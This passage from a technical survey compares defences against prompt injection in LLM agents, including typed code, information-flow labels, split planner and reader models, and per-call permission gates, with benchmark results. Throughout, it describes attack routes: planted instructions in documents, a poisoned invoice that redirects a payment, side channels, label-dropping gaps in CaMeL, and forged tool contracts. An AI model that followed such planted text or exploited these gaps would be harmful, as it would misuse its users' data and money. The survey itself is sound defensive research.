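Odersky and colleagues also used two public benchmarks to measure whether agents perform worse when they have to write typed Scala. In tau2-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and the team averaged ten runs of each task. In SWE-bench Lite, an agent has to fix 300 real software problems from GitHub. The table shows the share of tasks agents solved.

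| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary tool calls | Typed Scala |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| tau2-bench, airline | MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| tau2-bench, airline | DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| tau2-bench, retail | gpt-oss-120b | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| tau2-bench, retail | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| tau2-bench, retail | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 75.5% |
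| SWE-bench Lite | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The agents did slightly better with Scala in customer service and slightly worse at fixing software, where the difference was five problems out of 300. The models rarely had trouble with the compiler, even though there is little Scala code with capture checking for them to learn from. On tau2-bench, 0.32% to 7.93% of their programs needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and those programs averaged 1.06 to 1.39 retries. Common mistakes included mishandling missing values and dollar signs, which have a special meaning in Scala text. Compiling usually took less than a second.

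The small gains on tau2-bench probably don't come from capability tracking. The Scala agents received structured results and could combine several steps in one program, which Hugging Face had also found helpful. The customer-service tools returned plain data, so this comparison does not measure how much harder wrapped data is for agents to work with.

A third test comes closer to that. It uses AgentDojo, which plants prompt injections in the data of simulated agents for banking, office work, team chat and travel. Odersky and colleagues rewrote AgentDojo's tools so that emails, reviews and similar material arrived wrapped, then compared TACIT with CaMeL, another defence, described in the next section. With the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four domains, and far fewer in office work (52.9% against 81.4%). With Gemini 2.5 Pro the two were closer, except in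 travel, where TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%. The comparison did not include an undefended agent, so it does not show how much either defence reduces task completion.

Only one injection succeeded in 1,926 trials. A user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the hotel reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Odersky and colleagues reply that the policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, so the type system had not failed. That seems right, although the attacker's recommendation did reach the user.

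It is harder to tell how much the compiler contributed to this result. The model's instructions for the AgentDojo version state that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, which suggests that this version allowed some of the actions that the library for classified files forbids. The agent's model also never read the wrapped text where the attackers had hidden their commands, which alone may have stopped many of the attacks.

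### What the compiler does not check

A program can leak information through a side channel such as timing. For example, the function inside `map` could run for a long time if a contract contains a certain clause and finish at once if it does not. The function is pure, so the compiler accepts it. The agent can then learn one fact about the contract from the delay, and repeated calls could reveal more. Miller and Shapiro also left side channels out of their model.

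External commands run outside Scala, so the compiler's guarantees do not apply to them, and the remaining safeguard is the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues advise limiting that list to specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. Their examples of safe commands include `sbt`, Scala's build tool. But `sbt` compiles and runs a project's own code, so an agent that can edit the project could use it to run code that never went through safe mode.

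Some library modules need unsafe features internally, for example to cache earlier results. A programmer can mark such a module `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then treats it as safe without checking. If the programmer is wrong, every program that uses the module may be able to bypass the language's restrictions. The compiler itself must also be trusted. Miller calls the platform beneath a set of programs their central point of failure. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable".

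Finally, the compiler does not check whether an answer is correct. If a supplier's hidden text causes the trusted second model to misreport a liability clause, the false summary passes every check. The agent cannot notice the mistake because it never reads the summary, so the user must catch it.

### LACUNA and the scope around a gap

TACIT's library has to grant permissions at the agent's request. Several of the same researchers then built a system, described in *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which the developer's own program determines what the agent may use. The developer leaves a gap in a Scala program and describes in words what belongs there, for example `agent[Double]("average the three prices")`. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if the developer had typed it there, and checks that it produces the right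 type of value, here a decimal number.

Code can use only the names in scope where it appears, meaning those that the surrounding program has made available there. With capture checking on, the scope around the gap becomes the agent's set of permissions. A developer can put one gap where the contracts are in scope but the network is not, and a later gap where the network is in scope but the contracts are not. If a contract contains a hidden instruction to send the text away, the model can write the call, but it has no network capability to use at the first gap. This protection also requires safe mode, because code could otherwise get around the scope through reflection or external commands.

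LACUNA rejects faulty code as a whole. In one example, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. It writes the subtraction correctly but then returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100. Python would have carried out the subtraction before the error was detected.

LACUNA reduced agents' usefulness more than TACIT did in its tests. On 392 tau2-bench tasks, the model deepseek-v4-flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That gap of 14 percentage points is large, though the paper calls the results "on par". The smaller gemini-3.1-flash-lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code that deepseek-v4-flash wrote for the retail tasks and 89% of what the Gemini model wrote for the telecom tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that part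 of the problem is that models are trained on less Scala than Python. The two systems' results are not directly comparable, since the models differ and LACUNA's tests ran each task only once, but they suggest that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on how much of its work an agent has to express as typed code.

More attacks also succeeded. Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo's injections against LACUNA with the two models from TACIT's test, and the attack succeeded in eight of 1,898 trials. They don't analyse the eight cases, but they acknowledge that the compiler cannot stop an attacker who persuades a model to misuse a capability the task needs. The compiler enforces whatever scope the developer chose, so any unnecessary capability left in scope is also available to an attacker.

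## How can a system use information without being able to pass it on?

LACUNA's developer can protect the contracts by keeping the network out of scope wherever the contracts are in scope, but some jobs need both. Suppose the company wants its agent to write to each supplier with questions about that supplier's own contract. The agent has to read all three contracts and send mail, and the company's only restriction is that no supplier should learn another's terms.

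Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives private data to a service, such as a program that calculates taxes. The service has to read the data to do its job, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to anyone else, including the service's owner. Lampson listed ways the data could leak that a designer might overlook. The service could save the data in a file for its owner to read later, or encode it in the bill. It could also signal the data by varying how heavily it loads the machine, which another program could measure.

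Checking each step separately does not prevent the leak, because it happens when text flows from one permitted step to another. The agent may read the second supplier's contract and may write to the first supplier, but its message must not contain the second supplier's prices. Odersky and colleagues see this weakness both in permission rules and in asking users to confirm actions. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) add in *Flowsh* that a fixed list of permitted websites is either insecure or too restrictive, because a web address can carry confidential text. A better check would consider where the text in the message came from.

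### Labels for readers and sources

Information-flow control provides that record by attaching labels to data. A confidentiality label restricts where a value may go, and an integrity label records whether the value comes from a trusted source. *SPA* (2026) links confidentiality labels to Bell and LaPadula's security model and integrity labels to Biba's, both from the 1970s.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine the two. In one version of their scheme, each value's label consists of the set of people who may read it and a mark of "trusted" or "untrusted". When software computes a new value from two others, it takes the stricter part of each label:

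- Only people who may read both original values may read the new one.
- The new value is trusted only if both original values are trusted.

For example, suppose Alice's agent has a draft budget that Alice wrote and that she and Bob may read. Carol emails Alice some corrections. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its readers, so only Alice and Carol may read this one. The email is untrusted because it came from outside. If the agent adds the corrections to the budget, the updated budget's set of readers is {Alice, Bob} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice}.

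| Value | Who may read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Draft budget | Alice, Bob | Trusted |
| Carol's email | Alice, Carol | Untrusted |
| Budget with Carol's corrections | Alice | Untrusted |

Before the agent sends anything, software outside the model checks that every recipient may read everything in the message. The agent can send the draft to Bob but not to Carol. It also can't send Bob the corrected budget, because he has no permission to read Carol's email. Carol might not mind Bob seeing it, but the software has no record of that.

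A second rule allows actions with consequences, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision and its details depend entirely on trusted sources. The rule about readers would stop a prompt injection in Carol's email from making the agent send the draft to a stranger, but not from making it send the draft to Bob. A company can require actions to satisfy both rules or at least one. If one is enough, Alice can deliberately share the draft with Carol, as long as nothing untrusted has influenced the agent.

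### Labels inside a conversation

Software can track a value as it moves between variables in an ordinary program, but not as it passes through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model processes a single stream of tokens that may combine several sources. Once Alice's agent has read both the budget and Carol's email, nobody can reliably tell which of them its next sentence depends on. The safe assumption is that it depends on both, so everything the model writes from then on gets the strictest label in the conversation. One untrusted email can therefore block every later bank transfer, even unrelated ones.

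Costa and colleagues mention a possible refinement. Software estimates which messages influenced an answer, then runs the model again with only those messages, so the new answer can have a less strict label. Most designs instead keep the restricted text out of the main conversation.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. The privileged model has tools but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller passes data between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

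1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. It tells the privileged model only this name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

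If the email contains an order to delete all mail, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting anything. Willison allows the privileged model to receive an answer from the quarantined model only if it is a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check it against the list. Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text undoes the protection.

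In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced the CaMeL system, Debenedetti and colleagues identified another weakness. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes. If an attacker has added a line to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

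CaMeL adds labels to the two-model design. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance, in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the plan might look like this:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
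document = find_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter runs the plan one line at a time and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. The notes are untrusted because other people can edit them. The interpreter computes `address` from `notes`, so `address` is untrusted too, regardless of what the quarantined model returned. Before the last line runs, the interpreter calls a policy for `send_email`. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes such a policy as a Python function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The policy could refuse to send a document to an address taken from the notes, or the system could ask the user to approve the email.

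Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels "capabilities", but they are tags on data rather than references that give access to something. Willison notes that the design also has a privacy benefit, because the planning model never needs the private text. A company could use a powerful model on someone else's servers for planning and a smaller one on its own machine for reading.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

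Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test TACIT, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed far fewer in a run on the full benchmark, only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, although none of 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL's results also varied widely in the comparison with TACIT. Its protection has been more consistent than its usefulness, which seems to depend heavily on the model, the policies and how the testers connected CaMeL to the benchmark.

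In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the effect of the policies separately by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with each of two models. With the policies off but the two-model design still in place, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks with one model and 70.8% with the other. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Attacks succeeded in five of the 622 completed runs without policies and in none of the 588 with them.

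The policies therefore stopped only a few attacks and almost halved the number of completed tasks. They stopped so few partly because of the attacks in the benchmark. Garby and colleagues estimate that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The two-model design alone usually stops those attacks. An attacker who knew the design would probably target a detail such as Bob's address, where the labels matter more.

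Even the two-model design failed in a few runs without policies. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan that went through the file's instructions one by one, with a branch for each tool. This let whoever wrote the file choose which tools the agent used.

Tasks of this kind also explain some of the lost usefulness. Costa and colleagues found that many banking tasks require an agent to read an untrusted file and do what it says. A policy against acting on untrusted text has to block these tasks, and the benchmark counts them as failures. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which enforces similar rules in the programming language Haskell, had the same problem. Garby and colleagues report that its policies reduced the number of completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to eight, while CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions.

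### FIDES and planning one step at a time

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan every step before seeing any result. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, whose planner can choose each step after the previous one has finished. FIDES keeps a label for the planner's conversation, which normally starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, FIDES shows the planner only the parts that would leave this label unchanged. It stores the rest in variables and shows the planner the variables' names. The planner may therefore see an email's trusted date but not its untrusted text.

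The planner can still pass a variable to a tool. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a colleague, the planner has a quarantined model write the summary and puts the resulting variable into the message. The summary is untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

Sometimes the next step depends on what the text says. Suppose the user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. The planner gives the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and reads only the answer. FIDES records in the label that the answer can only be yes or no. A policy can then accept the answer even though it is untrusted, because an attacker can control only one bit of what the planner reads. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the time and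 participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. A hostile email could still cause the agent to add a false meeting, but it could not make the planner send money.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o, but without the yes-or-no answers. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an agent with no checks. With FIDES's policies on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes, which the team inspected and judged harmless or wrongly scored. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

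| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables restored some of the task completion lost to the policies, except in travel. In travel, the policies allowed most tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so they didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, while FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are old now, and newer ones may well do better, but they could not complete tasks that the policies forbid.

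### When labels spread too far

A label can only become stricter as values combine, so a long task tends to end with data that the agent can hardly send anywhere. The problem is worse for agents that run shell commands, because a command can open files and contact websites that the agent never named. Kim and colleagues built Flowsh to carry labels through such commands. It runs each command in a sandbox, records every file the command opens and every site it contacts, and combines all their labels into one. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and the policy allows them. It checks each network request before it goes out, since nobody can take back data that another server has received. Flowsh also stores the labels with the files, so they still apply if the agent opens a file in a later conversation.

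The team tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, running each three times. For the attacks, they assumed the worst case, that an attacker controls everything the model writes once the planted text has reached it. All 51 attack runs succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything, and none of 40 succeeded against Flowsh. Here too, the protection greatly reduced how much ordinary work agents finished. With nobody available to approve exceptions, they completed 58.8% of the ordinary runs with Flowsh, compared with 94.1% in the permissive sandbox.

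Agents completed only six of 27 runs on tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data, another case of the "lethal trifecta". They completed all 24 of the other runs.

Flowsh also makes labels stricter than necessary. It treats a file as fully read if a command merely opens it, and it gives everything from a site such as GitHub the same label. More precise labels can help. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), Santos-Grueiro checks each argument of a tool call separately. For example, an agent may quote an untrusted error log in a comment, and trusted software may accept a file path from the log after checking it. But the log can't determine who receives a message or whether someone has approved a change. The agent safely completed 231 of 400 test runs on coding tasks, and Santos-Grueiro observed no untrusted text getting past these checks.

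Users can also approve exceptions. With an ideal approver, who rejected every attack and accepted everything else, agents using Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office runs and needed 1.2 approvals per completed run. The permissive sandbox needed 6.7 when it asked about every action it could not guarantee to be safe. However, Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that real users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. They have not tested whether people make better decisions with the extra information that Flowsh can provide.

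Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. A policy can also stop a task very late, because CaMeL checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it. Suppose a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but its plan leaves out that step. The agent could analyse the incident at length before CaMeL refused to let it disconnect the computer. Nikolaou and colleagues check the order of steps in the whole plan before it starts and tell the planning model what to repair.

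Garby and colleagues let the planning model write some exceptions itself. Their agent, Randori, can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable, but only in the plan, before it reads any outside data. Across three models, Randori completed between 64.6% and 75% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. When the team removed this option for two of the models, their results fell by about ten percentage points or more.

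### When labels miss a leak

A label helps only if the software carries it through every operation, and Garby and colleagues found operations where CaMeL drops it. For example, if a plan inserts an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted.

CaMeL also misses information revealed by the steps a program skips. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true and changes it to false only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as depending on the secret balance. The program can then send an email whenever `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high even if the email contains no number. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak since the 1970s.

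CaMeL also retries failed plans, using code outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. An attacker who could adapt the plan between attempts could recover the whole secret this way.

FIDES leaves some leaks open by design. It restricts where the agent sends data, but someone who can see the order of the agent's tool calls may be able to infer what it has read. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would be too restrictive, because after reading a secret the agent could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects. FIDES also doesn't guarantee against leaks through timing or the length of network messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists side channels as one of three main gaps in CaMeL and suggests making operations take the same time whatever the data, which would close only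 the channels that depend on timing. Lampson's example from half a century ago, a service that leaks data by varying its load on the machine, is still a problem.

### When the content itself is false

Labels record who may have influenced a text, but not whether the text is true. In FIDES, an instruction in a hostile email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent will then deliver to the right person. A company could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then the agent could no longer summarize email from outside the company.

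Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. A user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed the user's instruction and made the attacker's payment. A label could have prevented this only by blocking every payment based on an untrusted file, including payments for genuine bills. CaMeL has the same weakness, though Debenedetti and colleagues say it is not meant to stop such attacks.

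False content is an even greater problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two-model design to such agents. The planning model never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch in advance for each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker cannot add a new action to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. For example, an advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to the attacker's website. Policies help little here, because a click at a given point on the screen might close a notice, delete a file or log someone in.

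## How are an agent's permissions fitted to one task?

Suppose the company now lets its agent pay the three suppliers as well as compare their contracts. The harness gives the agent a payment tool that takes an account number and an amount. An invoice arrives in which a thief has inserted a line announcing new bank details. The agent reads the line and calls the payment tool with the thief's account number. The payment goes through because the company gave the agent permission to pay people.

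The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing a permission it legitimately holds, as a user once did with the Tymshare compiler and the billing file. SC Media points out that identity checks don't catch this, because they establish who is making a request but not whether anyone asked for it. An agent that reads outside text is especially prone to the problem because it may treat any sentence it reads as an order, so a stranger can try to misdirect it by sending an invoice. Only a user of the shared computer could misdirect the compiler, and only by naming a file.

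### Two questions about one payment

Many developers build agents on a framework, which is a ready-made harness. For a payment, the framework could separately check whether the agent may use the payment tool at all and whether it may pay this amount to this account. A developer can settle the first question before the agent starts by choosing its tools, but the second can't be settled until the model has written the call.

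Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three popular products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. By default, all three restrict which tools an agent has, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. LangChain, for example, looks up the tool by the name the model gives, checks that the values have the right form, and runs the tool, so a thief's account number would pass the check. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a key with limited rights, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

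Developers can add their own check to any of the three, and Stripe's servers, which the audit did not cover, may do more checking. Mellafe Zuvic also built the remedy that the audit argues for. Still, the gap matters if models make such calls, and a companion test of 27 models found that they do. Twelve cheaper models attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. One flagship model never attempted it, and two of the cheaper models did so in every trial.

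### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a piece of ordinary software between the model and its tools. It compares each call with a policy that the operator has written, in five stages:

1. **Scope.** The tool must be in the policy. ScopeGate refuses a call to any other tool.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted value must be on its allowlist. The thief's account fails here, because the list contains only the suppliers' verified accounts.
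3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number between zero and the operator's maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** A call with lasting effects may need a key from trusted software, which allows a payment service to recognise a repeated request. ScopeGate refuses the call if the key is missing.
5. **Default deny.** The call runs only if it has passed every earlier stage. An error inside ScopeGate counts as a refusal.

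An early prototype got the third stage wrong, even though the check looks trivial. It checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers have a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and any such comparison with NaN is false, so the prototype let NaN through. The current version checks whether the amount is a real number within range.

No part of the policy may come from a model. If a model could add payees to the list, the hidden line in the invoice could make it add the thief's account before the payment.

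In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker, while ScopeGate blocked the same call at its second stage. ScopeGate also blocked 48 hand-written attempts to bypass it, such as account names with invisible characters. A model playing the attacker then tried for 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main test, but ten is too few to tell how often it would block legitimate work in practice.

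ScopeGate checks each call separately, so it would allow several payments just below the ceiling if each had its own key and went to an approved account. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator write rules that also refer to earlier calls in the session, but it reports no tests. Both systems depend on someone knowing in advance which accounts and amounts are acceptable. A policy that covers every task the agent might do will be broader than any single task needs.

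### Hiding tools until the task needs them

An agent summarizing an email doesn't need a tool for sending mail. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which shows the model only the tools it needs for the current step.

RACG relies on a description of each tool, called a contract. The contract lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, its risk (low, medium or high) and any authorization it needs. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget and send the reply. RACG proceeds as follows:

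1. It searches for the best chain of tools from the present state to the goal. Here the chain is search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it.
2. It shows the model only the first tool in that chain, then recalculates after each step.
3. The sending tool is high-risk and requires the fact `recipient_confirmed`. Reading the email establishes this fact from verified details, such as the sender's address.
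4. Once the draft exists and the recipient is confirmed, the sending tool appears.

If the user asks only for a summary, no chain leads through the sending tool and the model never sees it.

RACG selects the chain with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. A medium-risk tool counts 1 and a high-risk tool counts 4, so a one-step shortcut through a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ. With λ = 2, the shortcut scores 9, and RACG selects any safe chain of up to eight steps instead. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut scores 3, which is lower than the score of a safe chain of four steps. RACG then selects a shortcut that nobody has authorized and withholds it, so the task stalls.

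Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools. Their simulated agent followed every planted instruction whose tool was visible to it. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible, compared with 25% under a method that also follows the chain but doesn't account for risk, and none under RACG. At λ = 2 the agent completed every task, but at λ = 0.5 it failed half of the tasks that needed an authorized risky tool. In tests with seven real models, the attack success rates were the same, 25% and zero, and the models used about 17% more tokens with RACG than with the method that doesn't account for risk.

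The zero is true almost by definition, because a model can't call a tool that the harness won't run. The 25% is also an artefact of the test design, because the researchers built a dangerous shortcut into that share of the attack tasks. Hiding tools did not stop the agent from finishing its work, which is a more informative result. But the benchmark supplied each task's goal as an exact list of facts, and real users don't phrase requests that way.

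The people who write the contracts decide what a task needs. When attackers could forge an authorization such as `recipient_confirmed`, their success rate with RACG rose back to 25%. A follow-up, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026), examines attacks that alter the contracts themselves. Relabelling the sending tool as low-risk has no effect on its own, because the tool still isn't part of the chain for a summary. Falsely claiming that the tool produces a finished summary succeeds, because RACG then selects it as the quickest route. Iyer and Babu stop such forgeries by checking signatures, comparing each contract with a trusted copy and discarding effects that a tool did not declare, but someone still has to make sure the trusted copy is correct.

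Even perfect contracts would not have saved the company's money, because RACG does not check the payee or the amount once the payment tool is visible.

### Permissions drafted by a model

IntentCap does check such values, based on where each one came from. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report them in one GitHub issue (a post in a software project's task list). The user names the project, `org/proj`, but a PDF contains hidden instructions to post the issue in an attacker's project instead.

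In IntentCap, a model drafts a short-lived permission called a lease, and ordinary software decides whether to accept it. Each field of the lease may be filled from only one kind of source:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected files, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a written procedure for extracting tables, supply the steps.
- The tool's definition supplies the inputs it accepts and the credentials it uses.
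- Files and tool results supply observed values, such as the numbers in the tables.

For the GitHub issue, the model drafts a single-use lease to create one issue in `org/proj`, with a pointer to the words in the user's request that name the project. The checker follows the pointer, confirms that the lease grants nothing beyond what the user selected, and lets the call run. The checker refuses a lease that names the attacker's project because the user's request has no matching words. This method resembles applying FIDES's labels to every field of a permission.

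The user's request therefore sets the maximum permissions, and the model decides which of them the task needs. The checker refuses a draft that is too broad, while a draft that is too narrow causes a legitimate call to fail. A vague request such as "pay this month's invoices" is a problem because it names no payees, and an invoice is not allowed to supply them. The user would have to select each payee or authorize a rule for choosing them. The prototype applies the same restriction to a document that the user pastes into the conversation, because it cannot determine who wrote the text.

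Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events from four benchmarks. The checker accepted none of the 3,746 unsafe or otherwise security-sensitive events that it should have refused, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they treated the four sources as one, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so keeping the sources apart matters. A replay contains only events recorded earlier, and the team has not yet measured how often live attacks succeed, how much delay the checks add or whether an attacker could fool the software that labels the sources.

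### Signed permissions at a gateway

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, leave the model out of the decision. A developer writes a policy in advance, and the agent must obtain a signed token for each call. The token is a capability for one action on one resource. In their banking policy, the tool for sending money has these conditions:

| Condition | Setting |
|---|---|
| Purpose the agent declares | Paying a bill or sending a payment |
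| Permission it must already hold | Checking the balance |
| Lifetime of the token | 30 seconds |
| Number of calls | One |
| Protected value | The recipient, which needs support from a trusted source |
| Agent's trust score | At least 0.8 |

The agent proposes a payment and declares its purpose. A policy engine checks the conditions and signs a token if all of them hold. Before forwarding the payment, a separate gateway verifies the token's signature, expiry time and remaining calls, and checks that the token matches the request. The declared purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, and a deceived model will still declare "paying a bill". The rule about the recipient protects the company because the thief's account appears only in the invoice. An agent can pass part of its permission to a helper agent, but only with the same or a shorter lifetime and no extra calls.

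Every refusal also multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7, so a first refusal lowers it from the default starting score of 0.8 to 0.56. Each normal call then closes 1% of the remaining gap between the score and 1. At that rate, a single refused request would bar the agent from payments until it had made 79 normal calls. That may be reasonable after an attack, but the same penalty applies to an honest mistake.

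Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases. AgentCap cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there were no attacks, it lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run.

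Some of the attacks that still succeeded only needed the model to write something, which no check on tools can prevent. The others exploited mistakes in the policy, where the researchers had left a value unprotected or failed to label a field as untrusted. A policy can also be too strict. AgentCap's analyser, which looks for conflicts, found two contradictory rules in a customer-service policy that prevented any agent from ever getting permission to delete a customer.

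With GPT-4o, AgentCap stopped about as many attacks as Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates the policy when the task starts. AgentCap completed more tasks (78.4% against 68.0% when there were no attacks), because Progent's policies often ruled out values that nobody had anticipated. This result favours policies written by people, but it overstates their advantage, because the researchers wrote AgentCap's policies after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A company's developers rarely know their upcoming tasks so well.

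### Checking just before the call runs

Reviewing each tool before installing it can fail to catch a dangerous one, as *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose two add-ons for sending mail have identical code, but the written description of one tells the model to use a fixed template, while that of the other tells it to copy a password into the message. A review of the code can't distinguish them, but the difference appears in the model's call to the tool.

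PACE therefore decides whether to allow each call immediately before it runs. One check traces whether secrets or untrusted text could have influenced the call. Another compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorizes, using human-prepared descriptions of those effects. The table gives results on AgentDojo for PACE and AgentCap. PACE's attack figures are for the most successful type of attack, so they are not comparable with AgentCap's.

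| System | Model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| PACE | Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0% | −2.9 points |
| PACE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | −0.4 points |
| PACE | gpt-5.6-luna | 100% | 8.1% | −1.7 points |

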